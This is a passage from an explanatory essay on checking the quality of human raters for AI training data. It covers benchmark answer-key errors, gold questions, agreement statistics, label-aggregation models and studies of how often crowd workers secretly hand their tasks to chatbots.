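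Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They argued that questions this specialised need several reviewers, because one reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. If a single objection were enough to count an answer as disputed, the 18% figure would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's.

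The rule for counting disagreements therefore explains much of the gap. Neither rule is clearly right, because a lone dissenter may have misunderstood the question or be the only reviewer who knows the subject. Even the lowest figure is high for an answer key. A chemist who knew every correct answer would average only about 82% on a quiz whose answer key was wrong on 18% of the questions, barely above the pass mark that Meta used.

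Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, later checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists reviewed each one, several AI models tried to solve it, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Two separate groups of experts corrected another 1,143, which went into the new version, and 689 remained uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, since some corrections concerned the wording or the explanation. Models scored 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, which suggests that many good answers had been marked wrong under the old key. But the checkers also used models as evidence, so the new version may favour answers that models agree on.

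An ordinary medical quiz should have fewer errors than this. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models got wrong, and a model will nearly always seem to get a question wrong if the key is faulty. Suppose experts write 100 questions and make a mistake in the key for 5 of them. A model that can answer 90% of the other 95 will fail 9.5 of those on average, plus the 5 with faulty keys. About a third of the questions that "defeat" the model are then simply wrong. In general, if e is the share of faulty keys and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions,

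share of surviving questions with a faulty key = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If the model improves to 99%, the share rises to 84%, even though the experts are no more careless. The same arithmetic explains why so many people in the kayak study owned no kayak. Vendors that pay experts for "stumpers" have this problem, and it gets worse as models improve. Even carefully written questions can have smaller faults. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified, so their grading key allows for the different choices the models made.

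A vendor can catch many of these errors by having a second expert solve each question before seeing the answer key. For the Swahili project, two doctors would work out each dose separately and discuss any difference. This roughly doubles the cost of writing the test, but the vendor can reuse the questions for later applicants, at least until someone posts the answers online.

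## What do test questions and agreement between raters reveal?

Once two doctors have agreed on the answers to a medical quiz, the vendor has to decide how many questions to ask and how many an applicant must get right. Suppose it asks ten questions and sets the pass mark at eight. If p is an applicant's chance of getting each question right, then

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k = 8, 9 and 10

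where C(10, k) is the number of ways of getting exactly k questions right. A qualified applicant who gets 85% of such questions right passes 82% of the time. An impostor who gets 50% right, about what guessing between two options would give, passes 5.5% of the time.

If 300 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, about 574 of the 700 qualified people pass, along with 16 impostors, so 2.8% of the people admitted are impostors. But if the impostors use a model that gets 95% of the questions right, about 297 of them pass and make up 34% of those admitted. The vendor would then do better to admit everyone, since only 30% of the applicants are impostors.

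A stricter pass mark makes this worse. If the vendor requires ten out of ten, it admits about 138 qualified people and 180 impostors, so 57% are impostors. A longer test doesn't help much. With 30 questions and a pass mark of 24, almost nobody passes by guessing, but impostors who use a model still make up about a third of those admitted. Supervision helps more. If it stops three-quarters of the impostors from using a model, so that they have to guess, the share of impostors among those admitted by the original test falls to about 13%.

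Retakes help people who guess. With three retakes, each on new questions, a guesser has a 20% chance of passing at least once, and the 2.8% in the first example rises to about 8%. But nearly all the qualified applicants eventually pass too, including the 126 who failed at the first attempt. A vendor that urgently needs Swahili-speaking doctors may accept the extra guessers.

### Gold questions during the work

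A screening test covers one sitting, but a vendor can use gold questions for as long as the rater keeps working. The main weakness of gold questions is that a small number of them measures accuracy only roughly. If a rater gets 16 of 20 right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, so they could be very good or little better than a guesser.

If the vendor dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 15 of 20 gold questions right, it will lose about 7% of raters whose true accuracy is 85% and keep about 25% of those whose true accuracy is 65%. Adding questions narrows the uncertainty slowly. For a rater who gets 80 out of 100 right, the confidence interval for true accuracy still runs from about 71% to 87%. If one task in 20 is a gold question, a rater has to complete 2,000 tasks to answer 100 of them. At five minutes a task, that takes more than four weeks of full-time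 work, and the project may be over by then.

A vendor can get gold questions by having experts answer a sample of ordinary tasks, as Meta did for MENLO. It can also plant an error in a good answer. For example, a doctor could change 150 mg to 500 mg in a sound Swahili answer about paracetamol, which leaves no doubt about which version is better. But planted errors only test for mistakes the doctor thought of.

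Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out two requirements for gold questions in preference data. The answer has to be certain, because a question that would split careful people evenly can't distinguish a careful rater from a random one. The question also has to look like the rest of the work, so that raters treat it the same way. They suggest using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

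Liu and colleagues find candidates cheaply by running a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keeping those where its predicted chance that people prefer answer A is furthest from 50%. They recommend that human experts check the selection. They tested this method on six existing preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons where it was most certain.

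In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, they then compared these realistic questions with obvious ones, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type, they divided the raters into those who got every gold question right and those who got at least one wrong, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining tasks. The gap was wider for the realistic questions, which makes sense because anyone who reads English can follow an instruction to pick the first option.

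Using a reward model to choose questions for specialist work favours comparisons that are already easy for a model, so a rater who asks a chatbot will probably get them right too. If the reward model has learned to favour fluent Swahili, it may rate the answer with the overdose as better, with high confidence. The vendor would then penalise the doctor who noticed the dose, unless another doctor had checked the gold questions first.

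Raters can also adjust their effort to what the check requires. If a bonus depends on reaching a certain score, someone who would pass comfortably can save time by working less carefully. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that this makes extra gold questions less useful than ordinary statistics would predict. With n questions, the variance in who earns the bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore reduces this variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

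A rater who can recognise gold questions can answer those carefully and rush the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) shows that workers who cooperate can identify gold questions because the typical gold set is small. A vendor can make this harder by retiring each question after a few uses, but then it must keep paying experts for new ones.

For many safety judgments, no expert can give a certain answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label items from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. Human raters would probably disagree more. A vendor could use only clear cases, such as an explicit threat to kill someone, as gold questions. Those would catch people who aren't reading,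 but they wouldn't show whether a rater can tell a joke about a neighbour from a threat.

### Measuring agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, a vendor can compare raters with each other. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. But if nearly every message in a batch is harmless, two people who mark everything harmless without reading it will agree every time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

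κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha, which Meta used for MENLO, has the same basic form for simple categories but calculates chance agreement from all raters' labels combined.

Correcting for chance agreement creates a problem because kappa then also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose two raters work independently and are each right about 90% of messages. They agree on 82% of them: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. If half the messages are harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are harmful, each rater marks 86% of messages harmless, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25, even though the raters are just as accurate. Since harmful messages are usually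 rare in real traffic, a low kappa on safety labels may reflect the mix of messages in the batch more than the raters' accuracy.

High agreement can also mislead, as with the three Swahili raters who all missed the same grammatical error. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe a real case in which raters looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

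A vendor can always raise agreement by removing the rater who agrees least with the others. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) observe in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that this process has no natural stopping point and ends with a single rater and perfect agreement. If a Swahili team has one doctor and four fluent speakers with no medical training, the doctor may well agree least with the others and be removed first.

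### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Majority voting treats all raters as equally good. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the true answers. They were interested in patient records, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. For safety labels, the method works like this:

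1. Make a first guess at the true label of every message, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses. Estimate how often the rater says "harmful" when a message is harmful, and how often when it is harmless. Also estimate what share of all messages is harmful.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each message is harmful, giving more weight to people who seem to make fewer mistakes.
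4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Data vendors can use this method. Toloka, for example, documents a version of it in its Crowd-Kit software, but that doesn't show how often vendors use it on paid projects.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that a message belongs to a category is proportional to how common the category is, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the label they gave if that category were correct. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with three raters, restated here with safety labels. Suppose 20% of messages are harmful and the estimated rates are as follows:

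| Rater | Says "harmful" when it is | Says "harmful" when it isn't | Label for this message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The two calculations are:

Harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the message is harmful is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three raters called it harmful. The probability is low partly because harmful messages are rare in this batch. If half of all messages were harmful, it would be 34%. A buyer who worries more about missing a threat than about a false alarm might still have another person review the message.

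The method can also use labels from raters who lean one way. A very cautious rater may mark many harmless messages as harmful and so agree poorly with everyone else. But if that rater almost never misses a real threat, their "harmless" label is strong evidence that a message is harmless. A rater whose labels are unrelated to the content has no effect, because they mark harmful and harmless messages as harmful at the same rate, and the two rates cancel out.

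In Passonneau and Carpenter's study, up to 25 crowd workers labelled each sentence with the sense in which it used a particular word. The model gave most of the labels a high probability of being correct, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as with the conventional approach. These probabilities are the model's estimates, so they would be too high if many workers had made the same mistake.

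A simpler case shows how much weighting can gain. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others guess between two options. A majority vote is right when the good rater is right and at least one guesser agrees (0.9 × 0.75), or when the good rater is wrong and both guessers happen to be right (0.1 × 0.25). That comes to 70%. If the vendor knows each rater's accuracy p, it can weight their votes by the log-odds:

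weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The good rater gets a weight of about 2.2 and the guessers get zero, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A rater who is right 60% of the time would get a weight of about 0.41, so six of them would all have to agree to outvote the good one. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) cites work on this optimal weighted majority rule and describes weighted votes as an important family of methods.

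However, the vendor couldn't learn these weights from the three raters' labels alone. Every pair of raters agrees half the time, whether or not it includes the good rater, so their agreement doesn't show who knows the subject. Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters who do better than chance, because their answers then match more often than guesses would. With only one Swahili-speaking doctor on the team, the vendor would need gold questions or outside evidence to know that she is the rater to trust.

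### A simpler model of spammers

Hovy and colleagues developed MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, mainly to deal with MTurk workers who answer quickly without reading. For every label, MACE assumes that the worker either tried or "spammed". A worker who tries always gives the correct answer. A worker who spams picks a label according to a fixed habit, such as always choosing the first option, whatever the item says. If θ is the chance that a worker tries and ξ(a) is how often they pick label a when spamming, then

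P(label a | true label t) = θ × [1 if a = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

Like Dawid and Skene's method, MACE alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating how reliable each worker is. It estimates fewer quantities, which reduces the risk of finding coincidental patterns.

Hovy and colleagues tested it on three sets of MTurk labels for which experts had supplied answers. They correlated each worker's true accuracy with estimates from several methods. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

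| Estimate of a worker's reliability | Whether one sentence follows from another | Order of events | Sense of a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with others | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, best version | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Kappa did so badly on word senses because nearly all raters correctly chose the same few labels. MACE improved the labels themselves much less. Its accuracy was 93% on the first task, compared with 90% for a majority vote, and 94% compared with 93% on the second. Both methods were 99% accurate on the third. When the researchers kept only the 75% of items on which MACE was most confident, its accuracy was at least 98% on all three tasks. For these tasks, MACE was more useful for deciding whom to rehire or which items to check than for correcting every label.

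MACE assumes that everyone who tries is right, which doesn't suit unqualified raters. Someone with weak Swahili may read every message slowly and still miss the same idioms, and MACE can only treat those mistakes as spam. Dawid and Skene's model describes such a rater better because it allows honest people to make errors. But it treats all harmful messages alike, so a rater who recognises every open threat and misses every veiled one would look moderately accurate.

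Both models also need a reasonable number of labels from each person. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models on four datasets, one of them from an online game in which half the players had labelled 13 items or fewer. Models that accounted for differences between raters generally did better than those that didn't, but a model that estimated each person separately could overfit, treating chance patterns in the data as real. One remedy is a version of Dawid and Skene's model that assumes newcomers are roughly like the rest of the group until evidence shows otherwise. A vendor should be careful with that assumption if its newest recruits came through a less reliable channel.

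### When raters share a mistake

These methods assume that, for a given true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another. That assumption is false if two raters have consulted the same chatbot.

Suppose a doctor and two other people compare pairs of medical answers. The doctor is right 90% of the time. The other two secretly copy the same model, which is right 70% of the time. They agree with each other on every item, and the doctor agrees with them on 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Majority voting would give the model's answer every time. Dawid and Skene's method would start from those answers and estimate the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the doctor's at 66%, so a vendor that used these estimates to dismiss its least accurate rater would dismiss the doctor.

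Even without using a chatbot, two fluent speakers with no medical training would also make the doctor look like the unreliable rater if they always preferred the better-written answer.

Nor is it enough for each rater to use a different chatbot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, using items that 100 people had already labelled. Kohli then measured how many independent votes the nine were worth:

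effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.13).

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% that independent voting would predict. Methods for combining answers, such as Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, and no such method can recover a correct answer that none of the judges gave.

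Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since the reference was the majority view of the 100 people and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people had disagreed. The models are also a year or more old. Still, their errors were strongly correlated, and the correlation persisted when Kohli changed the instructions and when the task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Human raters' errors overlap too, but less. By the same measure, Kohli found that their ratings were worth about 4 to 6 effective votes.

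Statisticians can try to model the overlap in raters' errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this for panels of language models, whose errors overlap because they share training data and designs. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a result that allowing for correlated errors can change which label is most likely to be correct. Kohli mentions another method that cut errors by up to 25% by modelling influences common to several judges. But a vendor doesn't know which of its raters are using a language model, whereas someone who builds a panel knows which models are on it.

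### Looking for what a chatbot didn't supply

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to evaluate raters' work when some of them may have used a language model. The buyer labels the same items with a language model, then checks whether raters agree with each other in ways that the model's labels don't explain. The method adapts peer prediction, a family of techniques that score people by how well their answers match those of others.

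First, the method groups the items by the label that the buyer's model gave them. Within each group, it compares a rater with a randomly chosen peer. The rater gains a point if the two agree on the same item, and loses a point if the rater's answer to that item matches the peer's answer to a different item from the group. The score is the average over many such comparisons:

score = (agreement on the same item) − (agreement across different items)

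Suppose the buyer's model prefers answer A in 100 comparisons. Two careful raters notice the same faults and choose B in the same 20, so they agree on all 100. Their answers to different items match about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The method subtracts this from their 100% agreement on the same items, so each scores 0.32. A third rater, who copies the model and always chooses A, matches a careful rater 80% of the time on both the same item and different items, and so scores zero.

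In theory, the method can deter every kind of cheating if the buyer's labels account for everything the cheats' labels share with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues found that the buyer's labels generally don't do this. When they asked the same model the same questions several times, its answers shared patterns that one set of labels didn't fully capture.

A weaker assumption held up better. It says that, after allowing for the buyer's labels, two honest people's answers have more in common than two sets of answers copied from a model, or than a copied set and an honest one. This was generally true when the buyer and the cheat used the same model. The assumption is enough to deal with people who copy the model on some or all items, or who answer at random. It doesn't protect against someone who does the work properly and then blends their own answers with the model's, but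 people trying to save effort have little reason to do that.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. In one, five MTurk workers had judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary raters and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers replaced some of these people with three kinds of simulated cheat, which copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd.

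The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A coin flip would give 0.5.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Dawid and Skene | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The improvement was largest for preference data, where the new method was also steadier. In the worst tenth of trials, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.41 or less on preferences, so it tended to rank the cheats above the honest raters. The equivalent figure for the new method was 0.77. The older method often did better when all the cheats guessed or repeated the most common label instead of using a model.

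These results are encouraging, but the test conditions somewhat favored the method. In these comparisons the buyer used GPT-4, the same model the cheats used, and a real vendor may not guess the cheats' model correctly. The researchers also had to treat all the original raters as honest, although some may have cheated. Even at 0.85, an honest rater would score below a cheat in 15% of random pairings, so the score is better suited to choosing whom to investigate than to banning raters automatically.

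The method is also less suited to rare expertise, because a rater earns points only for knowledge that a peer shares. If one doctor works with four people who have no medical training, nobody else notices the overdoses she notices, and she may score no better than someone who copies the model's answers. The buyer would need at least a second doctor on the same items. As models improve, honest experts will more often agree with the buyer's model. The method will then have less to reward, because an expert who agrees after careful thought submits the same label as a rater who pasted in the model's answer.

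### Differences of opinion and lack of skill

In safety work, qualified people may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, but all the methods so far treat disagreement mainly as a sign that somebody is wrong. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists with similar training to apply the same detailed scoring rules to 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health.

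The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly. The study used the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. On one quality, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where a buyer would most want a reliable label.

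In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One approach put immediate safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person talking, and a third on the person's culture. An answer that quickly sends someone to a crisis line could score well under the first approach and badly under the second.

The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how much the profession disagrees. The correlations may also be low partly because four capable models wrote the answers, which may have differed little in quality. And people can find good reasons for a rating after they have given it. But it would be hard to argue that these three disagreed because they didn't know psychiatry. If a vendor applied Dawid and Skene's method to the psychiatrists' labels, the method might mark one of them as unreliable for holding a minority view.

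Background affects the safety judgments of other raters as well as psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which raters' demographics predicted much of the disagreement. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, warns against treating low agreement as evidence of poor data, because an ambiguous item or unclear instructions may have caused it.

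The pattern of disagreement can help distinguish ambiguous text from careless work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, raters disagreed most often about whether a text was negative or neutral, probably because people often express political criticism in Setswana indirectly. In the fifth to seventh batches, disagreement rose across all pairs of labels. Since the language had not become more ambiguous, a decline in the raters' care or working process is a better explanation for that rise.

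*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a more formal version of this comparison. It separates variation in ratings into three parts: variation from the items, from raters' general tendencies, and from how a particular rater judges a particular kind of item beyond those general effects. A rater who is strict about everything would show up in the second part. The third part is harder to interpret because it would include both a rater with strong views on religious jokes and a rater who doesn't understand drug doses.

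Repeating an item a few weeks later can identify people who guess, since their answers will often change. It can't separate values from ignorance, because someone who wrongly believes that a small child can take an adult tablet will give the same answer both times. Asking for a reason is more informative because it can show whether the answer rests on a factual mistake, such as "the tablet is safe at that weight," or on an opinion about what the product should do, such as "a chatbot should always send parents to a clinic."

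A vendor can make the distinction easier by splitting up the task. For the paracetamol comparison, it could ask what dose each answer recommends, whether that dose is safe for a ten-kilogram child, and whether a chatbot should give doses to parents at all. A wrong answer to the first question suggests poor Swahili or careless reading, and a wrong answer to the second suggests a lack of medical knowledge. The first two questions would make good gold questions. Two excellent doctors might disagree on the third, and if the buyer has a policy on it, the buyer should tell them.

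## How many raters hand their work to a language model, and can it be caught?

A rater can paste all three of those questions about paracetamol into a chatbot and submit its replies. About half a year after ChatGPT came out, researchers began measuring how often paid online workers do this. Most of their figures come from summary-writing tasks and opinion surveys on public platforms. For AI training itself, the public evidence is a few leaked documents and interviews, which show that raters use chatbots but not how many do.

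### Forty-six medical summaries

Later papers still quote the estimate in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) of EPFL, a Swiss university. Around 1 June 2023, they paid MTurk workers $1 for each medical research abstract condensed into about 100 words. The researchers expected each summary to take four minutes. They received 48 summaries from 44 people and removed two duplicates. A script on the page recorded every keystroke, including copying and pasting.

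GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier to estimate the probability that ChatGPT wrote a summary. Their human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier experiment, before ChatGPT existed. For the synthetic examples, they had ChatGPT write 320 summaries using the workers' instructions. The classifier sorted 99% of the test texts correctly, or 97% when they summarised abstracts that weren't in its training data.

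The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to ChatGPT when the cut-off was a probability of 50%, and 15 (33%) when it was 98%, which counted doubtful cases as human. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of cut-off. Because the sample was so small, the 95% intervals around the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke records to partly check the classifier. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the summaries, but many people paste pieces of the original abstract and rearrange them, so the researchers measured the longest passage each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 cases the overlap was below 10%, so the pasted text probably came from elsewhere, and the classifier attributed ten of those 13 to ChatGPT. It labelled all five summaries that people had typed in full as human. Five is too few to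 prove much, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human writing would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model, so the share they found may be higher than it would be for other work. But they trained the classifier only on unedited ChatGPT text, so it might have missed workers who used another model or rewrote the output.

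### Requests and obstacles

The same group's larger study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, appeared in 2025, but its data come from 2023, a few weeks after the first experiment. On Prolific, 161 people summarised abstracts without any instruction about AI. Three ways of counting put the share of model-written summaries at between 33% and 35%. One of them corrects for the classifier's mistakes. In its usual form, the correction is

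true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of model-written texts that the classifier flags and f is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. If the classifier flags 30% of a batch, the true share is about 29%, so the errors nearly cancel out. If it flags 6%, the true share is only about 1%, and most of the flagged people did their own work. The correction can rescue an estimate for a whole group, but it can't show which people in the group used a model.

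In the second experiment, the researchers randomly divided 720 people into nine groups, one for each combination of request and page format. People received no request, an indirect one ("Please do your best to summarize the abstract in your own words"), or a direct request not to use language models. They saw the abstract as ordinary text, as a picture, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

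By the classifier's estimate, 27.6% used a model when nothing discouraged them. A direct request combined with a picture reduced this to 15.9%. The indirect request changed the figure by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. People who admitted using a model finished about 22% faster than the rest, but when an obstacle was in place, none of the researchers' measures showed a significant time saving. The obstacles may have worked mainly by making the chatbot less convenient than writing the summary unaided.

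These measures would probably work less well now, because ChatGPT became able to read images while the researchers were writing their paper, and a rater can photograph any screen with a phone.

The model-written summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, compared with 31% for human ones. Earlier work had found that this measure tracks people's judgments of quality. The model-written summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a similarity index, compared with 27.1% for human ones. A developer that pays 500 Swahili speakers to show how differently people ask about fever would waste much of its money if their responses were this similar, though a hospital that needs one good summary wouldn't mind.

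The direct request also had a drawback, because people who received it kept fewer of the important keywords, even when the researchers looked only at summaries that seemed human. The researchers suspect that workers became nervous about reusing phrases from the abstract. A vendor that threatens raters over AI use could similarly make an honest doctor reluctant to copy a dose word for word, even though she should.

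### From one in three to one in twelve, or five in six

Newer counts vary too widely for any single figure to be of much use. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, asked workers on three platforms at two points in time about their use of generative AI. The answers hardly changed over time, but MTurk workers reported much more use than those on Prolific or Clickworker.

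In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the peer-prediction method), 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models to answer open-ended survey questions. Several recent papers cite this figure. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) repeats it alongside the EPFL estimates, but the EPFL group estimated how many summaries a model had written, while the 34% is the share of people who said they used one. If those people consulted a chatbot for one answer in ten, it would have influenced only 3.4% of all answers. On the other hand, some people who use chatbots don't admit it.

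In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) point out that nobody checked the 34% against what participants did on screen. For their own study, in July and August 2025, they paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something for every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using a model. One participant had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, and then deleted them.

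| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request to avoid AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |

The 8% on Prolific is four people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The difference between four people and none is weak evidence that the request worked. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised groups may have run many of the accounts.

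The 2023 and 2025 studies of Prolific workers used different tasks and detection methods, so the drop in language model use from about a third to 8% doesn't show that workers became more honest. The 2023 task was to condense a dense medical text. The 2025 task was to say how they felt about drones, which most people can do faster than they can instruct a chatbot. A rater's work can resemble either task. Choosing the friendlier of two replies is like the drone survey, while writing a checklist of everything a good answer about liver damage should contain is much more like the medical summaries and takes far longer.

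Self-reports were unreliable in both studies. None of the 150 Prolific participants in the drone survey admitted using a model, even though Xu and Malkin had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Paste records had flagged five of them. In the EPFL group's experiment, strict checks based on workers' behaviour caught 31 people, but only 11 of them admitted using a model. The checks missed another 31 people who did admit it.

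Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers who run such studies. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they attributed to a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or become better at spotting such answers. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

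### Software that fills in the whole survey

A rater who pastes in text from ChatGPT still opens the task, reads at least some of it and submits the answer. An automated agent, meaning a model that operates a web browser by itself, can do all of this unattended. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in the journal PNAS that such software could complete online surveys and pass the usual quality checks.

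Andrew Gordon and other researchers then studied how often this happens. Gordon works for Prolific, which funded the study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports the results from their April 2026 preprint. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, MTurk.

Before the count, the researchers tested the tool on 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, and it made no mistakes. But a tool that wrongly flagged 2.4% of human responses would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 124, so false alarms could account for every flag among the 12 suppliers. The test covered five agents, including Prolific's own, and is weaker evidence about an agent whose owner has instructed it to type slowly and make mistakes.

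Westwood had declined an invitation to join the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result, and that nobody outside the company could verify it because Prolific hadn't given other researchers access to its tool. The objection is serious, since a finding that survey panels are nearly free of bots helps a company that sells access to a panel. Two of the authors were Prolific employees and a third had once advised the company, but the rest were academics who said it hadn't paid them. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and wasn't involved in the study, called the work rigorous.

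Both findings can be true, because Westwood tested whether an agent could get through and Gordon counted how many were trying. Gordon also found that the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three AI chatbots he ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. He therefore concluded that most of the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts that click at random. He was reluctant to predict even a couple of months ahead.

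The MTurk figures in these two studies differ widely, at 16% and 83.7%, most likely because the studies counted different things. Xu and Malkin found no sign that any of their participants had used a browser agent, and most of the people they flagged had pasted in text by hand. For now, data vendors should probably worry more about pasting by hand than about browser agents. Pinzón also considers people who give fraudulent answers, sometimes with a model's help, a bigger problem than chatbots acting alone.

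Account holders who work for a vendor could still find agents useful. Identity checks and repeated selfies wouldn't expose them, because the right person is available to look into the camera whenever the vendor asks. Simple questions may work better, at least against agents that haven't been told to lie. When Xu and Malkin ran agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on their survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions meant for people.

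### Dismissals in AI training

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. According to one document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another had used a chatbot and told Cox, "I just needed a little boost." This contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer complained about the "authenticity" of the work.

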